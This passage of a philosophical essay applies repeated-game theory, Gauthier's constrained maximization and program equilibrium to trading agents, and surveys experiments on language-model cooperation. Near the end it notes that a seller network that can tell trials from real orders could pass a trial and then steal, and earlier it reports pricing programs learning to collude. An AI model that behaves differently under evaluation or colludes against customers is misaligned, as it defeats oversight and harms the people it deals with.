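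5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that shipping is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ = 0.9, honest trade is worth 30 to the seller and theft is worth 14. With δ = 0.4, honest trade is worth 5 and theft is worth 5.7.

The risk that no further order will come lowers δ, just as the risk of being switched off did. If the seller multiplies next week's gains by 0.9 for the delay, and the chance of another order is only one half, its effective δ is 0.45 and it steals. A patient seller can therefore be dishonest because its customers rarely come back.

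A high δ makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single game, repetition with a high enough δ can sustain that outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. But they note that permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. A seller has no reason to ship if it expects the buyer to default every week regardless of what the seller does.

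### The chance of discovery

So far the buyer has noticed every theft. Suppose it discovers a theft only with probability q. The theft gains the seller 2 now. Discovery costs it 2 a week from next week onwards, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. One theft therefore pays when

2 > q × 2δ/(1 − δ), or q < (1 − δ)/δ

For δ = 0.9 the threshold for the chance of discovery is about 11 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, one theft followed by lasting honesty is worth 31.1, slightly more than the 30 from never stealing. An undiscovered theft doesn't change the seller's situation, so the seller has the same reason to steal again next week. Stealing every week until the buyer finds out is worth 37.6.

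Whether a seller stays honest also depends on how much it could gain by stealing. At δ = 0.9, continuing the relationship is worth 18 more to the seller than permanent default, so even certain discovery won't deter a theft that adds more than 18. A long record of honesty on small orders is therefore poor evidence that the seller will be honest on a very large one.

These numbers help explain why Hobbes was so confident. His outcast loses far more than one customer, because without allies he "perisheth". If exposure costs the seller 200, a 1 per cent chance of discovery cancels a gain of 2. The argument is strong wherever exile is fatal, but much weaker for a trading program whose owner can quickly open a new account under another name.

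### Axelrod's tournaments

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Fourteen programs entered his first tournament and sixty-two entered his second. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move, won both. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, give the usual account of its merits: it is "nice", because it starts by cooperating; it retaliates at once when its partner defects; and it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again.

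Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a single match. Over ten rounds with the payoffs used here, it scores 9 against a program that always defects, and the defector scores 14. But tit-for-tat can still succeed in a tournament if enough of the other programs reciprocate, because two tit-for-tat programs score 30 each when they meet, while two defectors score 10 each. In a tournament with two programs of each kind, where every program plays the three others, each tit-for-tat program totals 48 and each defector totals 38. With one tit-for-tat program and three defectors, the tit-for-tat program totals 27 and each defector totals 34.

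Because tit-for-tat forgives, it deters cheating less strongly than grim trigger. A seller that cheats a tit-for-tat buyer once and then ships through the week of punishment gets 5 and then 0, where honesty would have brought 3 and 3. Honesty is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. With δ = 0.6, grim trigger would keep this seller honest but tit-for-tat would not. But grim trigger never resumes cooperation after an accidental defection. Two tit-for-tat programs can also go on punishing each other after one mistaken defection, which is why a variant called generous tit-for-tat overlooks about one defection in ten.

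Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in every population. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which higher-scoring strategies multiplied. In one, grim trigger grew from two copies to five, while tit-for-tat stayed at two. The most successful strategy, with six copies, repeated its last move after a good result and switched after a bad one. In his encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson describes tit-for-tat as one of infinitely many equilibria, each "a feasible moral norm". Playing tit-for-tat is rational if enough others play it.

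### Where the reason runs out

Suppose the seller and buyer both know that there will be exactly ten orders. The seller has nothing to lose after the tenth, so it will keep that payment without shipping, and a buyer who foresees this won't pay. Since both will default on the tenth order whatever happens on the ninth, the seller has no reason to ship the ninth either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier order. People cooperate more than this argument predicts. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts human cooperation in the final round of such games at typically 10 to 20 per cent, after a decline over the earlier rounds. The economist David Kreps and his colleagues showed that a selfish player can have reason to cooperate for most of the game to build a reputation that it exploits at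 the end, though the last buyer still loses its money.

Hobbes's own remedy was a state strong enough to make the punishment for breaking an agreement outweigh the gain. If a court would catch the seller one time in ten, a fine of more than 20 would protect even the last buyer, because the seller would ship to avoid the fine.

A court can't help if nobody can detect the default. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that nobody with such a ring would stay just. In the formula, the ring makes q equal to 0, so theft is more profitable at every δ below 1. Hobbes's Foole raises a similar case when he asks about seizing a kingdom "when it is impossible to receive hurt by it". Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such a rebellion to succeed, and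 that a successful usurper teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This is a good reason not to rebel, since would-be usurpers presumably overrate their chances, but it doesn't answer Glaucon, who stipulates that the ring works. Even without a ring, a seller with δ = 0.9 would profit from theft if it reasonably believed that the buyer would discover fewer than one theft in nine.

The argument also fails to protect a partner who is too weak to retaliate. Let c be the seller's weekly gain after the buyer has done its worst. The condition for honesty becomes

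δ ≥ 2/(5 − c)

If a buyer can hold the seller's payoff down to 1, the seller has reason to be honest when δ is at least 0.5. If the buyer can only hold it down to 2.5, perhaps because other customers make up most of the loss, δ must be at least 0.8. If the buyer can't hold it below 3, no δ below 1 is high enough. Hobbes tells us to acknowledge other people as our equals by nature, and adds that even if nature had made us unequal, people who think themselves equal will only make peace on equal terms. That gives us a reason to win over people whose consent to peace we need, but it gives the seller no reason to be fair to a buyer that has nowhere else to go, unless a court or other customers will punish the seller on the buyer's behalf.

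Repetition sustains harmful arrangements as readily as honest ones. Suppose two sellers agree to keep their prices high. Each gains 3 a week if both keep to the agreement, 5 if it undercuts the other, and 1 if they compete. These payoffs are the same as before, so a δ of 0.5 again lets them enforce the agreement, this time at their customers' expense. Affonso reports that Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs trained by trial and error learned to collude without being programmed to. The victim can even be a party to the arrangement. Suppose a seller ships two orders, steals the payment for the third, and repeats the pattern. With δ = 0.9, a buyer that knows this pattern values the relationship at 18.9 even in a week when it expects the theft, and permanent default at only 10. The buyer therefore keeps paying, although it loses every third payment, and neither side can gain by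 deviating.

### A rule with conditions

The resulting rule is "deliver if you want this trade to continue, the trade is worth more than what you could steal, and the buyer is likely to notice if you don't deliver and able to respond." This is a hypothetical imperative. All its conditions can change from one order to the next, and the seller's reason to deliver changes with them. That reason may be very strong when the buyer is a regular customer and absent when the buyer is closing down.

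Hobbes says that people call such dictates of reason laws "improperly", because they are theorems about what helps us to preserve and defend ourselves, though they are properly laws if we consider them as commands of God. He thinks they always oblige us to *want* everyone to keep them, but don't always oblige us to act on them, since someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others".

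Hobbes also describes a person whose honesty goes beyond calculated advantage. An unrighteous man, he says, may commit no injury and still be unrighteous, because he acts for apparent benefit rather than for justice. The just man scorns to owe the contentment of his life to fraud. Hobbes thinks this kind of courage is rare, and his answer to the Foole doesn't explain how calculating one's advantage could produce it. Some later writers have tried to supply that explanation with agents that commit themselves to cooperating or let their partners read their programs.

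### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Experiments with language models can test whether an agent cooperates when repetition makes it worthwhile and stops when it doesn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the same payoffs as the trading example and told each model to maximize its total score. After each round, the match had a stated probability of ending, so δ is 1 minus that probability. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

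| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

The Gemini model behaved roughly in line with the condition δ ≥ 0.5. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it had died out by the third of five phases in the tournament with the 75 per cent chance of ending. The researchers ran each condition only once, although each run contained hundreds of matches.

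The models also explained their moves, and the quality of their reasoning varied. In the fourth round of a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once and would probably defect again, so it defected. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which always opens by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection. Gemini must therefore have defected in the first two rounds, and it mistook the retaliation for hostility.

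Affonso tested 25 models on games that mostly lasted ten rounds, and told the models the number of rounds in advance. His prisoner's dilemma also used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 99 to 100 per cent and cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time throughout. These round-by-round figures pool the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games. The Claude and Gemini models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

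Gemini 3 Pro looks like the seller who builds a reputation and then steals the last payment. Affonso suggests that the Claude model may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not apply backward induction here. The Claude model's cooperation was conditional, since over all rounds it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5 per cent after a defection.

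The differences between generations are harder to explain as calculation. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. The payoffs had not changed, so the differences must come from how the companies built and trained the models.

Tewolde and colleagues compared single games with repeated ones. They instructed six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the condition is again δ ≥ 0.5. In single games the newer models nearly always defected. The average score was 7 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. It rose to 59 when the same players met repeatedly with δ = 0.8 and could see the last three rounds.

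Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made no difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All three values are above 0.5, so a careful calculator could cooperate at each of them, and the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. The results with changing partners fit the theory less well. When models met a new partner each round and could see its record, the score was only 32, and it fell to 23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under these conditions, models cooperated more when the chance of future rounds was lower. A weak buyer that relies on other customers to punish a dishonest seller would get little protection from these models.

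### Whether longer reasoning helps

Experiments in 2025 mostly found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models, even though their training to work through a problem at length before answering ought to make them better at seeing the long-term value of cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave pairs of models from four companies 100 trials each of a single prisoner's dilemma.

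| Company | Model without extended reasoning | Model with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | the same model, thinking at length: 96% |

An agent out for its own score should defect in a single game, so these results don't show that the reasoning was bad. In the more revealing repeated version, four players chose over ten rounds whether to contribute to a common pool, which the game doubled and divided equally. All-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740 points on average, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by letting them contribute, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

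Even this doesn't prove that o1 chose poor means to its own ends. The researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so no model could calculate the value of those interactions. Also, in a group of four, a player who stops contributing punishes everyone, including those who did nothing wrong, so reciprocity is much harder than between two traders.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let players punish selectively. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, decided how many to put into a shared pool, and chose whether to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens before any rewards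 or punishments. A single free-rider would get 47, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. By the formula for the seller, grim trigger can sustain full contribution if δ is at least 0.56.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 of the human players in an earlier study. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. The o1-mini players often chose the group without punishments, and one explained that contributing nothing there would maximize its payoff. The punishments in the other group could have made cooperation profitable, and o1-mini earned less per round than any other model except o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

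But o3-mini contributed more tokens as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest (though the last figure comes from a single run). And in the 2026 tests by Tewolde and colleagues, newer models defected in single games with or without extended reasoning. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on cooperation. It seems to make many models more likely to act on the incentives they identify, but whether they identify the long-term ones varies from model to model.

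### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested models on shared resources, such as a lake in which several agents fish. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The paper also tested a prompt based on universalization, the test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

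Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment, with three runs for each set-up. Five agents fished for up to twelve months and could talk after each catch. The remaining fish doubled every month up to a limit of 100 tons, and fishing ended for good if the stock fell below 5 tons. Large models sustained the lake with or without the prompt. Smaller models failed without the prompt, which the original study had found greatly lengthened their survival.

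The prompt, however, included a specific limit, with a warning that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than that. If the lake holds 100 tons, for instance, the five agents can take 10 each, because the remaining 50 tons will double. A small model may have failed simply because it couldn't do this calculation. To separate the effect of the principle from that of the arithmetic, researchers would have to give some agents only the limit, and ask others to imagine everyone doing the same without giving them the limit. An agent that empties the lake also loses its own future catch, so even a purely prudent agent would have reason to follow the prompt.

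### What models trained on human text can show

Language models learn from text that includes many examples of human cooperation and much game theory. A model that defects in the last of ten rounds may have worked out that the other player can no longer retaliate, or it may be repeating what textbooks say about final rounds. Li and Shirado hid the number of rounds partly for this reason, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is so common in training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorization of little use. Those conditions rule out reciting a fixed sequence of moves, but a model could still have learned from the literature, as a rule of thumb, to cooperate less when few rounds are likely to remain.

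Language models can behave differently from people in the prisoner's dilemma. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with human players. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had told the models that their partners would change.

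The behaviour of a single model can also vary greatly with the set-up. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it answered without explicit reasoning, however much of the game's history it could see. In Affonso's games, the same model cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after its partner had defected. This pattern is the reverse of tit-for-tat, and no sensible theory of self-interest recommends rewarding defection. A cooperation rate from one experiment is therefore weak evidence of a model's general skill in choosing means.

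When experimenters tell a model to maximize its points, they supply the goal and can check whether it finds good means. When they give it no goal, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, a generous contribution may come from foresight, concern for the group or a habit of sounding helpful. (Rewarding a model for moral conduct during training would also change its goals.) The best test of instrumental reasoning would be to change the incentives in ways that a remembered rule wouldn't cover. Suppose mutual default paid 2.5 rather than 1, and the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. The δ needed to deter cheating under grim trigger would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but the actual δ would be only 0.75. A model that calculates should then stop cooperating, while one that has merely learned that cooperation pays in long games would probably continue.

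## Becoming an agent that keeps its word when breaking it would pay

Once the buyer that is closing down has paid, the seller gains nothing by shipping. But before the payment, it may have had something to gain from being a seller that would ship. If the buyer can tell which sellers would ship, it pays only those, and they gain 3 while the others gain 1. A seller that would keep the money without shipping can gain 5 only if it can hide this from the buyer.

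In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a reply to Hobbes's Foole on this observation. He distinguishes a straightforward maximizer, which at every choice takes the act with the highest expected utility, from a constrained maximizer, which is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more. His argument for becoming a constrained maximizer runs as follows:

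1. Others cooperate only with agents they expect to cooperate.
2. An agent disposed to cooperate conditionally therefore gets more chances to cooperate, and earns more overall, than a straightforward maximizer.
3. A rational agent adopts whichever disposition serves its ends best.
4. An act that flows from a rational disposition is itself rational, even if another act would pay more at the time.

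The seller therefore acts rationally when it ships to the buyer that is closing down. Gauthier extends Hobbes's warning about covenant-breakers to agents that are willing to break a covenant but never have, because others may be able to tell that they are willing. This demands more than ordinary prudence. With exactly ten orders to fill, a merely prudent seller keeps the tenth payment without shipping, while a constrained maximizer that expects its buyer to be honest ships the tenth order too. The constrained maximizer also needs no sovereign to threaten it. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes this as a moral answer to the Foole, where Hobbes had given a political one.

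### How well agents must read each other

In an earlier essay, *Reason and Maximization*, Gauthier tacitly assumed that the two kinds of agent could always recognize each other. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Parfit pointed this out, and Gauthier then adopted the weaker assumption that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions fairly accurately, though not with certainty.

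How accurate the reading must be depends on the payoffs. Scale them so that exploiting a partner is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual default is worth u′. Agents meet in random pairs. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and loses everything to it. A constrained maximizer then expects

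u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

and a straightforward maximizer expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Setting the first total above the second and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

Dividing the trading agents' payoffs by 5 makes u″ 0.6 and u′ 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. In the original units, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a constrained maximizer averages 1.7 and a straightforward maximizer averages 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, so the straightforward maximizer does better.

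The threshold rises steeply as honest agents become rarer. It is 6.5 when they make up a tenth of the population, and it never falls below 2, however common they are. Recognition errors also compound, because p requires both agents to recognize each other. If each constrained maximizer recognizes the other four times in five, independently, p is 0.64. With r = 0.5, the disposition is then advantageous only if straightforward maximizers fool constrained maximizers less than about one time in four.

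The calculation is easier for a seller that takes payment in advance, because nobody can exploit it once it holds the money. Let a be the chance that a buyer trusts a seller that would ship, and b the chance that a buyer trusts one that would steal. The honest seller's expected payoff is 1 + 2a and the thief's is 1 + 4b, so honesty has the higher expected payoff if a is more than twice b.

The assumptions behind these calculations are harder to defend than the algebra. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier explains how useful it would be to recognize other agents' dispositions, but says little about whether people have this skill or how they acquire it. She also asks how cooperators are supposed to exclude cheats. Suppose the runners in a race agree not to take steroids, and one of them suspects a single rival. If he responds by taking steroids, he breaks his agreement with everyone, not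 just that rival, and if the others have similar suspicions, the agreement collapses. Two traders avoid this problem because either can refuse to deal with the other, but agents that share a lake can't avoid it.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a deeper objection, that the argument fits only a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's condition treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. If p/q is 3, for example, the constrained disposition is better only when more than a third of the population already has it. Below that share, each newcomer does better as a straightforward maximizer, so r falls further and honest agents disappear. Gauthier's condition can therefore explain why an honest community stays honest, but under it the members of a dishonest community have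 no reason to become honest one at a time.

### Whether the costly act is rational

Suppose the calculation favours honesty, the seller adopts the honest disposition, and the buyer pays. The seller would now do better, by its own standards, to keep the money without shipping. Gauthier's case for shipping depends entirely on the claim that the act is rational because the disposition behind it was rational to adopt.

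Parfit gave an example that makes the claim attractive. A man is stranded in the desert without money, and a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her when they arrive. He can't lie convincingly. If he would refuse to pay once he was safe, she will see this and leave him to die. So he has good reason to be someone who would pay. But once he reaches town, paying only makes him poorer.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle casts some doubt on the claim. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account before the afternoon. By then, drinking will bring you nothing except a day's illness. Knowing that, you may be unable to form the intention tonight.

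*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) examines another of Kavka's cases, in which the stakes are higher. A nuclear power wants only to minimize harm to everyone. It can probably prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation will only kill more people. Gauthier held that the intention is rational because it deters, that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and that retaliating must therefore be rational. MacIntosh observes that one can also argue in the opposite direction. Retaliation is plainly harmful and therefore irrational, so nobody can rationally intend it, however useful the intention would be.

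The philosopher Mark Vorobej went further, arguing that Gauthier's conclusion fails even by Gauthier's own standard. If acts inherit their rationality from the best disposition, a disposition to retaliate is best only until the attack happens. An agent that always acts on the best disposition should then change its disposition and not retaliate. By the same reasoning, the seller should be honest until the money arrives and then become dishonest.

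Gauthier replied that the agent had already allowed for the possibility of failure when it chose the disposition, so considering it again would count it twice. MacIntosh rejects this because deterrence was still possible when the agent chose, and now it isn't. He also tests several accounts of intention to see whether any could transmit rationality to the act. An intention might be a promise to oneself, but this agent doesn't care about promises. It might be a decision to stop deliberating, but after the attack the agent has an excellent reason to start again.

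Gauthier later narrowed his position to separate promises from failed threats. Under his new test, an agent should carry out its plan only if it will end up better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes, since he is poorer but alive. The seller also passes, since it gains 3 by shipping and would have gained 1 without the deal. The nuclear power fails, because its threat didn't prevent the attack and retaliation would add to the harm. Most people want these three results, but the test also requires the millionaire to drink the toxin. It doesn't resolve Vorobej's objection either, because a seller that keeps the money without shipping gains 5, which is also more than it would have gained without the deal.

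### Three answers

Edward McClennen appeals to resolute choice to defend the hitchhiker who pays. He contrasts the resolute agent, which sticks to its plan, with a "sophisticated" one, which predicts its own later choices and considers only plans that it will want to continue at every step. The sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that he won't pay, so he can't make a credible promise and dies, while the resolute one lives. In the coffee-break example, the later self could object that it no longer wanted what the plan was for. The hitchhiker can't make that objection, because throughout he wants above all to live and otherwise to keep his money.

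Even so, he needs a reason to pay once he is in town. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that a resolution can make an act rational if the act doesn't serve the agent's preferences. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should judge whole plans or single acts, so appealing to the whole plan doesn't settle the matter. Gauthier moved towards McClennen's view. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he stopped defending the details of his 1986 theory in 1993, and wrote about deliberation and resolve instead of utility maximization.

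A related defence appeals to team reasoning, in which each agent asks "What should we do?" and then does its part. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, finds significant similarities between constrained maximization, which can be read as a form of team reasoning, and earlier accounts of how people coordinate. Payment followed by delivery is the best combination for the two traders, so a seller that reasons this way ships. But a seller that asks only "What should *I* do?" makes no mistake about means, and it would need a further reason to think of itself as part of a team.

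MacIntosh's own solution is to keep the rule that rational acts maximize and apply it to the choice of ends. If having a different preference would serve an agent's current preferences, the agent should acquire it. The nuclear power should come to *want* to retaliate after an attack, so that its enemy has reason to fear it. The trading seller could give itself a large enough penalty for breaking promises. It would choose the penalty to win the buyer's trust, and then ship because it now prefers to.

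MacIntosh argues that once the money arrives, dropping the new preference in order to steal would be a bad choice judged by that preference, even though it has already served its purpose. The seller acquired it for instrumental reasons, but it is a preference for keeping promises for their own sake. Perhaps nobody can acquire a basic preference just by deciding to, but MacIntosh points out that a person could still arrange to be conditioned into having one.

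This repair is ingenious, and it suits machines better than people because a programmer can add a penalty in one line of code. But it justifies adopting any preference that benefits the agent. If a criminal gang would reward the seller well for enjoying fraud, and could check that the enjoyment was genuine, the seller would have the same reason to acquire a taste for fraud.

On the remaining view, it is rational to have the disposition but irrational to act on it. Kavka thinks that an agent in the deterrence case is open to criticism whatever it does. If it doesn't form the intention to retaliate, it irrationally invites an attack, and if it does, it intends something irrational. Parfit similarly held that it can be rational to make oneself behave irrationally. This view seems to describe the hitchhiker in town most accurately by the standard of instrumental rationality, because he has already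 arrived and paying serves none of his ends.

The drawback of this view is that a fully rational hitchhiker who accepts it can't sincerely promise to pay. He has to find a way to bind himself, perhaps by signing an enforceable contract, or he dies. McClennen's supporters conclude that a theory of rationality must be flawed if it leaves its followers in the desert. Their opponents say that the driver is simply rewarding a kind of irrationality, and that rewarding it doesn't make it rational. Both sides agree that, before the driver stops, the hitchhiker should try to become someone who will keep his word.

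### When a designer chooses the disposition

Engineers can choose a program's dispositions more easily than people can choose their own, which makes the dispute about the final act less pressing. MacIntosh considers treating a disposition as a mechanism, such as a reflex or a dead man's switch, and notes that building a machine can be rational whether or not the machine itself is. If buyers can inspect the seller's program, its owner has good reason to program it to ship every paid order, and doesn't need to decide whether the seller is being rational when it ships.

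The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that agents whose intentions are visible may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than by deciding afresh when it is time to act. It also describes how Peter Danielson put this idea into practice in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. He built moral robots that did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which each player does best to stand firm if the other gives way.

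Danielson's players are computer programs that can read and run one another, which creates a problem that human promisers don't have. If the seller's program runs the buyer's to predict its move, and the buyer's does the same, they may loop forever without either making a move. The same can happen when a program that copies its partner meets one that does the opposite. Danielson built programs that approximate two conditional policies and can still deal with copies of themselves. A constrained maximizer cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. A *reciprocal cooperator* also checks what would happen if it defected, and cooperates only if its partner would then defect too.

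The difference matters when they meet a program that always cooperates. With the trading agents' payoffs, each program in the left-hand column would score as follows against the program at the top:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
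| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins because it exploits the program that always cooperates. Gauthier says that a rational agent adopts the disposition that serves its ends best. In this population that disposition is reciprocal cooperation rather than constrained maximization, so his premises support a more exploitative agent than the one he wanted.

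The advantage disappears if there are no unconditional cooperators left to exploit, since the two conditional programs score the same against everything else in the table. But constrained maximizers don't reliably keep unconditional cooperators out of a population. They cooperate with them, so a few can survive for other programs to exploit. Selection doesn't leave just one form of reciprocity either. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, notes that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive in a model by Sethi and Somanathan.

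### Programs that read each other

Suppose two owners each submit a program to trade for them, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a combination of programs in which no owner could gain by submitting a different one. This program sustains honest trade in a single exchange: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, default." If both owners submit it, each gains 3. An owner who submits anything else faces a partner that defaults, and gains at most 1.

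This program is brittle. If one owner adds so much as a blank line, the two programs no longer match and both default. Logicians and AI researchers have designed a more robust version, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defaults. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

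These programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them. They will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A variant avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would default against a partner that always defaults. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it gains 3 from its own kind and 5 from a program that always cooperates.

Strictly, the owners of such programs are playing a different game from the original prisoner's dilemma, because they choose programs and one program's act can depend on the other program. It would therefore be misleading to say that the programs make cooperation rational in the original game. According to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, Danielson at first expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a dilemma played once, and later writers, among them Ken Binmore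 and Brian Skyrms, lowered these expectations. An owner who wants to trade, though, has little reason to care whether the original game has been solved or replaced.

The buyer does need to be reading the program that the seller will actually run. The seller's owner could show the buyer honest code and run something else. The owner could also replace an honest program as soon as the payment arrived, which would bring back Vorobej's problem in a practical form. Even the genuine code may not reveal much if the seller is a large neural network. A buyer can check a rule that fits on one page, but a network's code is mostly a list of numbers, and the buyer can't learn from reading them whether the seller will ship. The buyer could run a copy of the network on a trial order instead, but a seller that can distinguish trials from real orders could pass the trial and then steal the payment for a real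 order.

### Agents whose choices move together

Two agents may have reason to cooperate without reading each other at all, if they are sufficiently alike. Suppose two traders run copies of the same program and face the same simultaneous choice. Whatever one does, the other will do, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. If the likeness is imperfect, let c be the chance that the other agent chooses as you do. Then

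expected gain from cooperating = 3c

expected gain from defaulting = c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c

Cooperating is worth more than defaulting if 3c > 5 − 4c, which is true when c exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At c = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defaulting 1.8. But if a partner is merely generous, and cooperates 90 per cent of the time whatever you do, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defaulting 4.6.

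Decision theorists disagree about whether c should count. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you should expect if you learn that you have done it, so it recommends cooperating with a near-copy. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. It recommends defaulting, because your choice doesn't cause the other trader's and you gain more by defaulting whatever the other trader does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box corresponds to cooperating, and taking both corresponds to defaulting.

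Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives a different justification for cooperating. An agent following it treats its choice as the output of a procedure and picks the output that would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on that procedure. This includes what a copy of the agent does and what an accurate predictor expects the agent to do. Correlation alone doesn't count as dependence. If two traders both tend to default on Mondays because of separate faults in their clocks, neither should treat its own choice as settling the other's.

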